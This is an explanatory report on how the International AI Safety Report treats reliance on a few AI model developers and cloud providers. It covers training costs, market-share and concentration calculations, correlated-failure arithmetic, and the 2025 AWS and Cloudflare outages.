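# Market concentration and single points of failure in the International AI Safety Report

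## The reports and their warning about reliance on a few AI suppliers

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, meaning AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as ChatGPT. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. Its editions cover risks from AI-generated scams to the loss of human control over AI. The first two also warn about reliance on a few suppliers. A few companies train the leading models, and a few rent out the computers that run them. If hospitals, banks and government agencies all depend on those suppliers, one defect or interruption could disrupt many of them at the same time.

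### Three editions since 2023

The series began in November 2023 at the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom. The countries present, the European Union and the United Nations agreed to support a shared scientific report on advanced AI. The first version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), or the Interim Report, came out six months later for the AI Seoul Summit, and 75 experts contributed to it. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), or the 2025 Report, was the first full edition. It came out in January 2025, in time for a summit in Paris, with 96 expert contributors.

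Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full edition, the 2026 Report, in February 2026, with guidance from more than 100 experts. They narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and the edition has no section on market concentration. They meant it to complement broader assessments such as that of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Bengio co-chairs that panel, which released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

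Governments contribute to the series but do not control it. About 30 of them, together with the EU, the UN and (since the 2025 Report) the OECD, nominate the members of an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. The British government runs the secretariat jointly with Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. The independent experts who write the text have full discretion over it, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility. The 2025 Report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the supporting governments or of any individual writer. A warning in these editions is therefore a summary of research and commits no government to anything. Panel members who disagreed with the Interim Report could have their objections printed, and one did. Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish member, found the general tone "excessively negative".

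Bengio kept private companies out of the process for the Interim Report to avoid conflicts of interest. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the next edition, the 2025 Report. This change is especially relevant to the section on market concentration, because the reviewers included companies whose market position is its subject.

The editions describe evidence, gaps in the evidence and technical ways to reduce risk, but none of them recommends policies. They leave it to policymakers to decide how much caution is appropriate, so they don't call for breaking up a technology company or making hospitals keep a second supplier.

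### How a hospital comes to depend on an AI developer

Hospitals and banks do not normally train leading models themselves because it costs too much. Suppose a hospital buys a program that drafts discharge letters from doctors' notes. The firm that sold the program designed the screens and templates, but the letters are drafted by a model belonging to a developer, a company that trains general-purpose AI models. Each time a doctor asks for a draft, the program sends the notes and receives the draft through an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests to a model and get answers. The model runs in a data centre. The developer may own it, or may rent capacity from a cloud provider, a company that rents out the computing for training and running models. A bank might instead connect its own loan-processing system directly to the API, but it would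 depend on the model and the data centre in the same way. Bengio gives a simpler example, in which one company designs a customer service chatbot and another company's AI system powers it.

The hospital in this example has a contract with the software firm. It may have none with the developer or the cloud provider, but the drafting stops if either of their services stops. Any changes the developer makes may also reach the hospital. The Interim Report lists this among the technical factors that make many AI risks worse, since each update to a widely used system quickly reaches many users, along with any new vulnerability it introduces.

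Some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A hospital with enough computing power can run one on its own machines, so an outage at the developer would no longer affect it. However, hospitals that download the same model still share any flaw in it, and as Bengio points out, nobody can ensure that all existing copies receive a safety update. Customising a copy may remove the flaw, but does not always do so.

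### Market concentration and single points of failure

Both terms appear in the title of the relevant section in both editions, but only the 2025 Report defines them. Market concentration is "the degree to which a small number of companies control an industry", which reduces competition and gives those companies more control over prices and innovation. A single point of failure is "a part in a larger system whose failure disrupts the entire system". The Report gives the example of an AI system that is central to the economy or critical infrastructure, whose malfunction could cause widespread disruption across society.

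Market concentration and single points of failure don't imply each other, though the editions more or less treat them as one problem. A market can be highly concentrated while every customer keeps a working fallback, so the failure of the biggest supplier is an inconvenience. Ten developers could compete fiercely and still share a single point of failure if they all rented space in the same data centre.

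The editions also use "single point of failure" more loosely than its definition allows. The term describes a system with one critical part, like a bridge that hangs on a single cable. No AI model is in that position for a whole country's hospitals. If a third of them rely on one model and it fails, the rest carry on. In the editions, the term means a part on which so many organisations depend that its failure would cause harm far beyond any one of them.

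Both editions also connect market concentration to a separate worry about power. A few companies could dominate decisions about how AI develops and where it goes, and a few companies or governments could use a dominant model for manipulation or control (the 2025 Report adds censorship). That worry would remain even if the models never broke down, so the warning about reliance is a different argument and needs different evidence.

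### The argument in four steps

In the 2025 Report the argument is scattered over nine paragraphs. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. Leading models cost so much to develop that only a few companies can supply them.
2. Organisations in critical sectors adopt the same few models.
3. A fault in one model or service therefore hits many organisations at once.
4. Nobody has an established method for modelling how such failures spread.

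Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars up front, mainly for computing power, skilled staff and data. Answering each additional query then costs very little, so the company with the most customers can spread the up-front cost most thinly. Bengio adds a network effect, in which more users generate more data, which the developer can use to improve the model and attract more users. Both mechanisms favour whoever is already ahead. This is the least disputed part of the argument, and the 2025 Report describes a standing consensus that this market is highly concentrated.

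The argument needs the most support on adoption. The small number of suppliers does not show how many hospitals or banks share one, or what they use it for. If three developers were of equal size, a fault at one would reach about a third of the customers. A hospital that uses a model to tidy up letters could also wait a day for a fix, but one that uses it to sort emergency patients could not. The risk depends on how many organisations use the same model for work they cannot postpone, and the section on concentration gives no such figure for any sector. The 2025 Report is also inconsistent about how firmly it makes the point. In the body, it states that critical sectors "increasingly rely on AI" and that the dominant models are the backbone of many of their applications. In the executive summary, it states only that a bug could cause simultaneous failures if organisations across critical sectors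 all rely on a few systems.

Probability mostly explains why shared models lead to simultaneous failures. If ten hospitals each use a different AI supplier, and each supplier is down one day in a hundred, independently of the others, the chance that all ten hospitals lose the service on the same day is 0.01 to the tenth power, or one in 100 billion billion. If all ten use the same supplier, with the same record, they all lose the service together one day in a hundred. The average number of hospitals without service on a given day is 0.1 in both cases, but sharing a supplier makes an outage at all ten vastly more likely. This is called correlated failure, which means that failures in several organisations occur together more often than they would if they were independent.

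A fair objection is that one large supplier may well be more reliable than ten small ones. If the large supplier in this example is down on only one day in a thousand, the average hospital has a tenth of the downtime it had before. But all ten hospitals still go down on the same day, and a region may cope much better with one hospital in trouble than with ten. Whether the trade is worth it depends on how much worse a joint failure is than the same number of separate ones, which nobody has measured for AI.

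Bengio identifies the lack of established methods for modelling the impact of single points of failure as a key evidence gap. The impact is hard to model because the damage can spread beyond the organisations that use the faulty model. Finance, healthcare and cybersecurity depend on one another, so a failure at a bank can reach a business that uses no AI. To model this, a researcher would have to know which organisations use which model, which tasks they use it for, and what they would fall back on and for how long. The 2025 Report describes the data on where the vulnerabilities lie as "still emerging".

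Without models of a widespread failure, nobody can say how large the danger is, though the lack of models does not make a failure more likely. Neither the experts who give the warning nor the sceptics can show whether such a failure would be severe or mild. People designing safeguards also have difficulty knowing which dependence to remove first. The 2025 Report warns that mitigation may therefore be incomplete or ineffective. It does not conclude that the severity of a failure is unproven, though the same evidence gap supports that conclusion too.

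### What changed between the Interim Report and the 2025 Report

The section grew from four paragraphs of body text in May 2024 to nine in January 2025 but kept much of the original wording.

| | Interim Report, section 4.3.3 | 2025 Report, section 2.3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical sectors | finance, cybersecurity, defence | finance, healthcare, cybersecurity |
| Cost of a leading model | "hundreds of millions, or even billions" of dollars | hundreds of millions of dollars |
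| Scenarios | an attack disables a widely used API; banks that share a model make similar choices | a security flaw in a dominant model exposes many institutions |
| Cloud providers | absent | three companies hold two-thirds of the market |
| Modelling how failures spread | absent | a key evidence gap |

The change of sectors is less important than it looks, because the executive summary of the Interim Report already listed healthcare alongside finance. The later report's detailed section dropped defence and added healthcare, which brought it into line with that summary. Neither report's section supports its list with a sector-by-sector comparison, so the change is not evidence that hospitals became more exposed in the eight months between the reports, or that armies became less exposed.

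The lower cost is probably also a correction, since training costs were rising at the time and the 2025 Report elsewhere still includes the billion-dollar model, as a projection for 2027. The change hardly matters to the argument, because a company that cannot raise $1 billion usually cannot raise $300 million either.

A smaller edit in the executive summary bears more directly on the strength of the warning. In the Interim Report, market concentration "makes" societies more vulnerable to several systemic risks, the editions' term for risks that come from the widespread use of AI across society. In the 2025 Report, it "could make" them more vulnerable. Companies joined the reviewers between the two editions, but nothing in the text shows that they asked for the softer verb. The change may have come from the experts' work to improve the scientific rigour of all sections, which Bengio describes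 in the foreword. "Could make" also fits the argument better, because its adoption step has no numbers and its last step is a gap in knowledge.

The scenarios changed most between the two reports. The Interim Report has two. In one, a denial-of-service attack on a widely used AI API disrupts critical public infrastructure that relies on it. Such attacks typically flood a service with requests until it stops responding. In the other, several banks that rely on the same model unintentionally make similar choices, which could destabilise markets. The 2025 Report replaces both with a scenario in which a cybersecurity flaw in a dominant model could expose financial institutions, government agencies and other critical systems to coordinated attacks or system failures.

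These three problems differ. A denial-of-service attack leaves the model intact but unreachable. Users notice within minutes, and the remedy is a fallback. A security flaw can go unnoticed in a model that seems to work, and a fallback helps only if someone knows to switch to it. The 2025 Report introduces cloud providers but drops the outage from its scenarios, even though an outage is the most obvious risk for those providers.

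The bank example is the hardest to fit into the four steps because the model doesn't have to fail. Even if the model has no bugs, is safe from attackers and gives each bank sensible advice, it can create danger when all the banks follow that advice at once. Testing the model more thoroughly or keeping its servers running would not prevent this. The 2025 Report's general language about failures leaves out this case, which the Interim Report had described eight months earlier.

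## Why a few companies supply the models and the cloud

The 2025 Report attributes the small number of suppliers to four causes: the high fixed cost of training a leading model, the savings that come with a large customer base, the data that users generate, and three companies' control of most of the cloud. The evidence is good on cost but weak on user data. Control of the cloud needs separate treatment because the same companies can keep it even when developers compete fiercely over models.

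### What it costs to train a leading model

The computing for a leading model uses a lot of electricity and runs on GPUs, chips that carry out many calculations in parallel. Text and images cost money to collect, label and clean. Few people know how to build a leading model, so they can ask for very high salaries.

The International AI Safety Report illustrates the cost of training with a chart from Stanford University's AI Index. The chart starts in 2017 with the Transformer, the Google model whose design underlies today's language models, at an estimated $930. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost $4.3 million in 2020, and Google's Gemini Ultra cost $191.4 million in 2023. The cost therefore rose about 200,000-fold from the Transformer to Gemini Ultra, an average of nearly eightfold a year.

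The chart makes the trend look steeper than it is, because the Transformer was a small research model and a poor baseline for commercial ones. Elsewhere, the 2025 Report estimates that the cost of state-of-the-art models has multiplied by two to three each year. The chart also lists Meta's Llama 2, an open-weight model from 2023, at $3.9 million, about a fiftieth of what Gemini Ultra cost that year. Very few companies could afford to build the best model, though many could afford to build a usable one.

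These estimates are rough. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, an economics paper that Bengio cites, put the computing cost of Gemini Ultra at $130 million, about a third less. They also point out that such estimates usually leave out the trial runs before the final training run, so developers actually spend more. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, reported in a 2026 policy brief on AI markets that the five largest US technology companies spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025. Forecasts for 2026 stood at $660 billion. Those sums pay for data centres of every kind and are not training costs, but they give an idea of the spending a newcomer would have to compete with.

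A newcomer with enough money would still have trouble getting data and staff. Large technology companies have their own stores of searches, emails, photos and videos. Everyone else depends more on the open web, where text is becoming harder to collect. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79% of US news sites blocked the programs OpenAI uses to collect text. Developers can train on artificial data instead, but generating it takes computing power, which adds to their costs. Skilled researchers prefer employers who can give them plenty of computing power. A new company often has to pay a premium to hire them away from the market leaders.

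Bengio's other sources on barriers to entry include the 2023 initial report on foundation models (general-purpose models that others can adapt) by the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). According to Korinek and Vipra, the CMA proposed principles for keeping the market open, such as access to data and computing power. In a 2024 update, it warned that companies might restrict access to inputs they control, that established companies could distort the market, and that partnerships could extend their dominance. These warnings are weaker than a finding that newcomers are already shut out.

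Another source is *Big AI Can Centralize Decision-Making and Power, and That's a Problem*, by Brynjolfsson and Ng (2023), which Bengio also cites for the possibility that a single model could influence decisions in many organisations and sectors. That possibility is more relevant to the warning about shared failures than the barriers are.

### How size lowers the average cost

Because a developer pays for training only once, its average cost per user is:

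(fixed cost ÷ number of users) + (queries per user × cost per query)

Suppose training a model costs $200 million, close to the estimate for Gemini Ultra. According to Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI charged $1 in 2024 for 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) written by GPT-4o, which was probably close to its own cost. At that rate, a 500-token answer costs half a cent, and someone who asks 1,000 questions a year costs the developer $5. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a model that costs ten times as much to train.

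| Users | Average yearly cost per user, $200 million model | Average yearly cost per user, $2 billion model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $205 | $2,005 |
| 10 million | $25 | $205 |
| 100 million | $7 | $25 |
| 1 billion | $5.20 | $7 |

With the cheaper model, a developer with a million users must charge each of them $205 a year to break even, while a developer with 100 million users can charge $7. The smaller developer will not last long unless its model is far better or does something special. But growing from 100 million users to a billion saves only another $1.80 per user. If ten developers split a billion users equally, each would have costs per user within $2 of a monopolist's. Economies of scale explain why there aren't a thousand developers of leading models, but at this training cost the market could still support ten.

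When training costs $2 billion, a developer with 100 million users has an average cost of $25 per user, against $7 for one with a billion, and would struggle to match its prices. Korinek and Vipra argue that as training costs grow, a market of a given size can support fewer developers, and the industry moves towards a natural monopoly, in which one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. But the market is growing too, and they do not claim to know whether it or training costs will grow faster. If the training cost and the larger developer's number of users both rise tenfold, its average cost stays at $7 per user.

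Korinek and Vipra also report that in 2024 the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of answering queries. In the example, a developer would charge about $5 a year and never recover the $200 million. Customers benefit while such prices last, but investors cover the losses. Korinek and Vipra compare this with the early years of online platforms, when many companies lost money for years, most gave up, and the survivors gained considerable power over prices. A price war can therefore be an early stage of concentration, although nobody can tell from low prices alone whether most of the companies will drop out.

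Economies of scope probably matter more for shared failures. The same model can correct a letter, check computer code, plan a holiday and give health advice, so its developer can sell it in several industries without paying for training again. This makes the same model cheap for both hospitals and banks, and a flaw in it could affect both. By contrast, a company that makes software for hospital pharmacies does not normally supply banks, so a bug in its product stays in pharmacies.

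### The doubtful advantage from user data

Bengio calls the feedback from user data a network effect, but economists usually reserve that term for products that become more useful as other people join, like a telephone network. Korinek and Vipra point out that ChatGPT users gain very little directly when someone else signs up. Developers learn from user data, but Korinek and Vipra do not consider it the main source of improvement in models. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that a company that has fallen behind can gain more from new data than the leader if each extra batch helps much less than the one before.

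On the effect of user data, the 2025 Report cites two technical papers about how to continue training a model on new text. Developers clearly can do this, but papers about training methods cannot establish that doing so gives the biggest developer a lasting lead.

The rise of xAI is hard to explain if user data is decisive. Elon Musk founded the company in March 2023, and 17 months later it released a model that ranked third in the world by one popular measure. It had plenty of text because of its close relationship with the social network X, but it started without any chatbot users of its own. It also had a great deal of money, and Korinek and Vipra take its success as a sign that the market is open to anyone willing to spend enough, which fits the argument about fixed costs.

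The International AI Safety Report's section on concentration leaves out another possible feedback loop. Developers use their own models to write code and do research, so the developer with the best internal model can build the next one faster. If progress does not become harder too quickly, the leader could keep extending its lead. The OECD now includes self-improving capabilities among the features of AI markets that could threaten competition. This feedback loop could cause much more concentration than user data does, but as of April 2026, the latest month in the OECD's figures, no developer had stayed far ahead for long.

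### How much competition there is among models

In January 2025, Bengio wrote that the consensus about high market concentration "has continued to hold". Two months earlier, Korinek and Vipra, whom he cites in the same section, had described the market for leading models as "very dynamic, in a state of flux, and characterized by fierce competition". They had changed their minds since their first draft, from September 2023, which described a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model.

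By November 2024, 16 developers had produced models that beat the original GPT-4 on the LMSYS leaderboard. Its users choose the better of two models' answers, and their choices determine each model's rating, much as wins and losses do in chess. If one model's rating is Δ points higher than another's, the chance that people prefer its answer is 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)). OpenAI's best model was 37 points ahead of Google's, so people would prefer it about 55% of the time. They would prefer it to Anthropic's model, in fourth place, about 58% of the time. Differences this small hardly matter to a hospital that wants help with discharge letters.

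The OECD has measured the market since then, and its figures are the best evidence against the claim of lasting concentration. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 to 47. The number of text models on offer went from 22 to 453. Prices, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80%, so work that cost $100 at the start of the period cost a little over $20 at the end. (Total bills may still rise, because AI agents use far more tokens per task.)

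The OECD also tracks what it calls the AI Economic Frontier, the best performance available at each price. Eight developers had a model on this frontier in April 2026, up from two about three years earlier, and a developer usually stayed there for only a few months. A developer can reach the frontier with a cheap model of middling quality, as long as nobody offers a better one at that price. So an organisation that needs the most capable model for difficult work may have far fewer than eight developers to choose from.

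This evidence fits poorly with Bengio's definition of market concentration, which includes reduced competition and more control over prices. A company with firm control over prices does not normally let them fall by 80%. But he was partly right. The OECD calls the market "highly oligopolistic", meaning that a few companies dominate it, and Korinek and Vipra noted that OpenAI still had a large lead in users and revenue after its technical lead had shrunk. A few big companies can dominate sales while undercutting one another on price. The 2025 Report's "consensus" is a fair description of market shares, but it leaves out findings about how the companies behave from a paper in the Report's own reference list.

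The OECD still calls the structural risks to competition "real, persistent and expected to intensify". Its main concerns are scarce inputs, the advantages of moving first, and companies that operate at several levels of the supply chain. A company that owns data centres, models and office software can favour its own products or make it harder for customers to leave. It could also give only selected customers access to its most capable models. Rising energy costs may also help such companies, which can absorb them more easily than smaller rivals can.

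### Why customers stay when they could leave

Falling prices are good evidence that developers lack firm control over the market, but much weaker evidence that organisations have stopped depending on the same few models, because customers can pay less and still use the same model.

*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes how open-weight models lower prices mainly by giving customers a credible alternative, even if few use it. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from China, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o at roughly a twentieth of the price, so OpenAI's customers could credibly threaten to leave. Such a threat puts pressure on a developer to charge less, and if its customers stay after it cuts prices, the structure of the market hardly changes. The same paper puts the cost of running a mid-sized open-weight model on rented or owned hardware at about $15,000 a month. A large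 hospital could afford that, though the models in this example were only about as good as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 from 2022.

Data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software firms can send requests to many different models, suggest that most customers did stay. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), which draws on an earlier study, closed models handled about 80% of the tokens there between May and September 2025. Closed models, which customers can use only through a company's service, cost $1.86 per million tokens on average. Open ones cost $0.23 and achieved about 90% of the performance. Customers were paying eight times as much for a fairly small improvement. (The paper puts the difference at about six times, which does not match its own prices.)

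Some of them no doubt needed the last 10%. For others, the reason was probably reliability or the trouble of moving. Switching is easier on OpenRouter than almost anywhere else, so closed models' share may well be higher among organisations that have built a model deep into their own systems. But most of OpenRouter's customers are not hospitals or banks, and the figures don't include how many of them used the same model.

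Switching models takes work, even when the new model is as good as the old one. A firm that sells letter-drafting software to hospitals, for example, will have spent months adjusting its instructions to one model, testing the results and adding safeguards against that model's typical mistakes. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) treats this know-how as a switching cost. In its mathematical model, a business that has adapted to one AI model can build a better application with it than with an equally capable rival. The business stays with its current supplier if a new supplier's model would only match the result it already gets.

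Technical standards make it somewhat easier to switch suppliers. The Model Context Protocol, for example, gives models a common way to connect to other software. But *Token Economics for LLM Agents* notes that customers are still tied to one supplier by things such as login systems and the records an AI service keeps of past work. Switching can become harder even while the price per token drops. Customers will eventually move if the difference in price or quality is large enough, but to keep working through an afternoon's outage, they need an alternative that is already running.

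### The cloud companies' share of the market

Cloud computing has not attracted as many new competitors. The 2025 Report puts the combined market share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 67% in its text, but in at least one digital copy, the caption of the accompanying chart puts it at "over ¾". The error may be in the original caption or only in the copy, since text-recognition software could easily mistake ⅔ for ¾. Either way, market data support the figure in the text.

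Bengio credits the chart to the data company Statista. An earlier Statista article on the same market, which Coogan (2024) reposted, cites Synergy Research Group for its estimates. Synergy's *Huge Cloud Market Sees a Strong Bounce in Growth Rate* (2024) gives Amazon 31%, Microsoft 25% and Google 11% for the first quarter of 2024, a total of 67%. Canalys' *Global cloud spending grows 21% in Q1 2024* puts the three companies' total for that quarter at 66%.

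Under other definitions of the market, the three companies' combined share is higher, but not above three quarters. Synergy's figure for public cloud alone, which excludes services hosted privately for a single customer, was 72%. The OECD uses an estimate of 74% for 2023. Gartner's (2025) figure of 82.1% for 2024 covers the top five companies, and only the narrower market for renting basic computing and storage.

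The 67% figure was slightly out of date by the time the 2025 Report appeared. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Surge Continues in Q3* (2024), published on 1 November 2024, about a month before Bengio's team finished writing, put the three companies at 31%, 20% and 13%, or 64% together. Microsoft's share fell partly because Synergy had moved some of Microsoft's revenue from cloud infrastructure to software, which did not change how much customers depended on the company.

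The three companies' combined share has barely changed since then. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) puts it at 61% in the third quarter of 2023, 62% a year later and 63% in 2025, after further revisions. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports Synergy's figures for the third quarter of 2026 as 26% for Amazon, 19% for Microsoft and 16% for Google, which again total 61%. Over those three years, Amazon lost share and Google gained it, while the market grew from $68 billion a quarter to $168 billion. The claim of lasting concentration holds up much better for the cloud than for models.

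These figures cover spending on all cloud infrastructure, including the computers behind websites, databases and payroll systems, a limitation that Bengio does not mention. The three companies' share of AI computing could therefore be higher or lower than 61%. AI was still a relatively small part of the companies' revenue from basic computing and storage when Gartner reported on it in August 2025, but it has grown quickly since. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* quotes Synergy's chief analyst, who put the growth of cloud services specific to generative AI at 165% a year. Developers also run models in their own data centres, which a survey of cloud spending can miss.

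The other works Bengio cites on this subject focus on the power of large technology companies. He cites Luitse (2024), a study of how cloud platforms developed, for the point that the AI industry increasingly depends on these companies for chips, APIs and storage. He cites Rikap (2024), a study of Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, for the link between the four companies' rising market value since the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and their accumulation of computing power, data and staff. According to both studies, smaller firms end up relying on companies they also compete with.

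### What the Herfindahl-Hirschman index adds

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each company's percentage share. Squaring gives the biggest companies most of the weight, so the index distinguishes between three equal companies and one giant with two small rivals, even if the three have a combined share of 61% in both cases. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal companies score 1,000.

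For the shares that Haranas reports for the third quarter of 2026, the calculation goes like this:

- Amazon, Microsoft and Google: 26² + 19² + 16² = 676 + 361 + 256 = 1,293
- Oracle and Alibaba, with 4% each: 32
- SpaceX, which owns xAI, with 3%: 9
- Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce, with 2% each: 12
- twelve companies with about 1% each: 12

The total is about 1,360. The companies too small to list would add 10 points at most, and rounding in the published shares could shift the result by around 60. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800, so worldwide cloud computing is well below that level. It has also become a little less concentrated, since the three leaders alone contributed 1,410 points a year earlier, when Amazon had 29%, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%.

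A worldwide index probably overstates how much choice customers have. The list includes China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, which few European hospitals would consider. Counting only the suppliers a customer could realistically use would raise the index.

The index also gives some indication of shared dependence. Dividing it by 10,000 gives the chance that two randomly chosen dollars of spending went to the same company. For the cloud in 2026, this chance is about 14%.

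The latest market shares for models in Korinek and Vipra are from the end of 2023, when OpenAI had 39% of spending on generative AI, Microsoft 30% and Google 7%. Those three shares alone give an index of 2,470, or about a one in four chance that two randomly chosen dollars went to the same seller. But Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. Counting the two companies as one supplier raises the index to at least 4,810, and the chance that two dollars paid for the same family of models to almost half. Market shares by seller therefore understate how many customers were exposed to the same flaws.

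Repeating this calculation for 2026 would be useful, but the OECD notes that data on market shares are difficult to obtain. The figure has probably fallen, since the number of developers has risen since 2023. The size of the fall depends on how many customers switched developers, which counts of available models do not measure.

### Chips, and the suppliers behind the suppliers

Chips are the most concentrated market. According to the OECD, Nvidia had 90% of the GPU market in 2023, and that share alone gives an index of 8,100. Korinek and Vipra cite a higher estimate, 98%, for data-centre GPUs in early 2024. These figures are nearly three years old, and they overstate Nvidia's share of AI computing as a whole, because Google trains models on chips of its own design that are not GPUs. Amazon and Microsoft were also developing their own chips in 2024. But even if Nvidia had since lost a third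 of its share, the index would be at least 3,600, far above the cloud's.

Concentration in the chip market helps explain why there are few AI developers, but it is less of a reason why many organisations might fail at once. If Nvidia stopped deliveries, the chips already in data centres would keep working, and so would the services that run on them. Over months, the shortage would raise prices and slow growth. A design flaw in a widely used chip would be more dangerous, since it would affect many data centres at the same time. The cloud market is far less concentrated than the chip market, but when a cloud provider's service stops, its customers can lose access within minutes.

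*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that several models on sale can all depend on the same cloud provider, chip supplier or distribution platform. A customer who looks only at the models may miss this shared dependence. Developers and cloud providers often have financial ties too. Korinek and Vipra report that by late 2024 Microsoft had invested close to $14 billion in OpenAI and was its exclusive cloud provider. Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had both invested in Anthropic, and Google Cloud was Anthropic's preferred provider.

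In the newest figures, Anthropic and SpaceX have entered Synergy's top ten cloud companies for the first time. Some of the new entrants may still depend on the older companies, because a developer that sells access to its models as a cloud service may rent computers from Amazon or Google. Their arrival may therefore not give customers more independent suppliers. For example, a hospital that signs contracts with two developers, so that one can take over if the other fails, may find that both run their models in the same company's data centres.

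## Outages: what happens when a shared service stops

Until both services stop, a hospital that uses AI from two developers may not know that they rent data centre space from the same company. What happens next depends on whether the developers, the hospital or its doctors have another way of doing the work.

### From the data centre to the ward

A fault in a data centre has to pass through the provider's cloud services, the developer's API and the letter-drafting program before it reaches the hospital. Any of these layers can stop it. The cloud provider can move work to another building, the developer can send requests to another region, and the software firm can switch to a second developer if it has prepared to. If none of them does, the doctors type their own letters until the service comes back.

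Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, explained its outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 in detail. Its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to DynamoDB, a database service, in the company's Northern Virginia region. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's address book, and AWS uses an automatic program to keep the addresses current. Three copies of that program run independently in separate locations so that updates continue if one fails.

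AWS ran the copies to prevent outages. That night, one of them was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its list of addresses was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's entry, a second copy had installed an even newer list. The slow copy overwrote that list with its old one. The second copy then deleted the old list as part of a routine clean-up, which left DynamoDB with no address and caused an outage.

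AWS restored the addresses in less than three hours, but the disruption went on for another twelve. EC2, which rents out computers, relies on DynamoDB to keep track of its physical servers and had been losing track of them all night. When DynamoDB came back, EC2 tried to register the servers again, but there were so many that registrations expired before they finished and went back into the queue. The engineers had no established procedure for this and eventually restarted parts of the system. New computers then started without working network connections, which made the automatic health checks unreliable, and these took healthy machines out of service. Callers to companies that use Amazon's call-centre service heard busy tones or silence.

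Computers that were already running before the fault kept running, and customers who had copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could use those. A hospital program that ran on the same few machines day and night might have worked normally if it did not need DynamoDB, but one that started extra machines for the morning rush would have had trouble, because launches were failing or unreliable for most of the morning on the US east coast. The fault also affected some customers in other regions, who could not sign in to AWS's management console because their logins depended on Northern Virginia.

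This outage is relevant to AI even though no general-purpose AI model failed in it. AI developers rent the same kinds of service, and the knock-on faults lasted much longer than the original one. A hospital that relies on an AI model could therefore be without it for much longer than the cloud provider takes to fix the first fault.

### The arithmetic with one, two, three or ten suppliers

In the earlier example, ten hospitals that each lose service on 1% of days have either one shared supplier or ten independent ones. Most real markets are somewhere in between, and the variance in the number of hospitals down each day is useful for comparing them. The variance is the average squared difference between that number and its long-run average of 0.1, so rare days with many failures count heavily.

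If each supplier fails independently on a share p of days, and the suppliers serve n₁, n₂, n₃ and so on hospitals, then:

variance = p(1 − p) × (n₁² + n₂² + n₃² + …)

With one supplier, the sum in brackets is 10², or 100. With ten suppliers, it is ten times 1², or 10, so the variance is a tenth as large. The table also shows two suppliers with five hospitals each, and three suppliers with four, three and three hospitals.

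| Suppliers | Average number down | Variance | Chance that any are down | Chance that five or more are down | Chance that all ten are down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 1.99% | 1.99% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 2.97% | 0.03% | 1 in a million |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 9.6% | about 1 in 40 million | 1 in 10²⁰ |

The sum of squares in the formula is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index again, on a different scale. For a given number of hospitals and failure rate, the variance is proportional to the index if market shares are measured by the number of hospitals each supplier serves and suppliers fail independently. This is a good reason to measure concentration by customers' use rather than by revenue, which can give a different result.

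A second supplier makes a total failure a hundred times less likely, but it doubles the chance of losing at least half the hospitals. Two suppliers are much safer than one if patients can go to the other five hospitals, but one is better if the region can't cope with losing five, because outages that large happen half as often with a single supplier. A third supplier solves most of this problem, since five hospitals then go down together only if two suppliers fail on the same day.

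The weakest assumption in this arithmetic is that suppliers fail independently. Suppose two developers are each down on 1% of days, and a tenth of that downtime comes from a company they both depend on. The chance that both are down on the same day rises from 1 in 10,000, or once in 27 years, to about 1 in 925, or once every two and a half years. Making the developers' own systems more reliable would hardly reduce joint outages, because the shared company causes more than nine tenths of them.

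### One fault at Cloudflare, two developers in trouble

One such shared company, Cloudflare, had an outage on 18 November 2025. Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. The outage affected OpenAI, Anthropic, the social network X and many other services, according to ThousandEyes (2025), a network-monitoring business owned by Cisco. A hospital that used Claude as its backup for ChatGPT could have had trouble with both.

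The fault began with a change to database permissions. Cloudflare (2025) explains that the change made a routine query return duplicate rows, which more than doubled the size of a file used by its bot-detection system. Cloudflare sends this file to its whole network every few minutes to keep up with new attacks. The enlarged file had more entries than the traffic software would accept, and the software crashed.

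For a while, the database produced good and bad files in turn, so the network recovered and failed again every few minutes. Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack, partly because their status page, which runs on other companies' machines, happened to go down at the same time. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and everything was back to normal at 17:06 UTC, nearly six hours after the trouble began.

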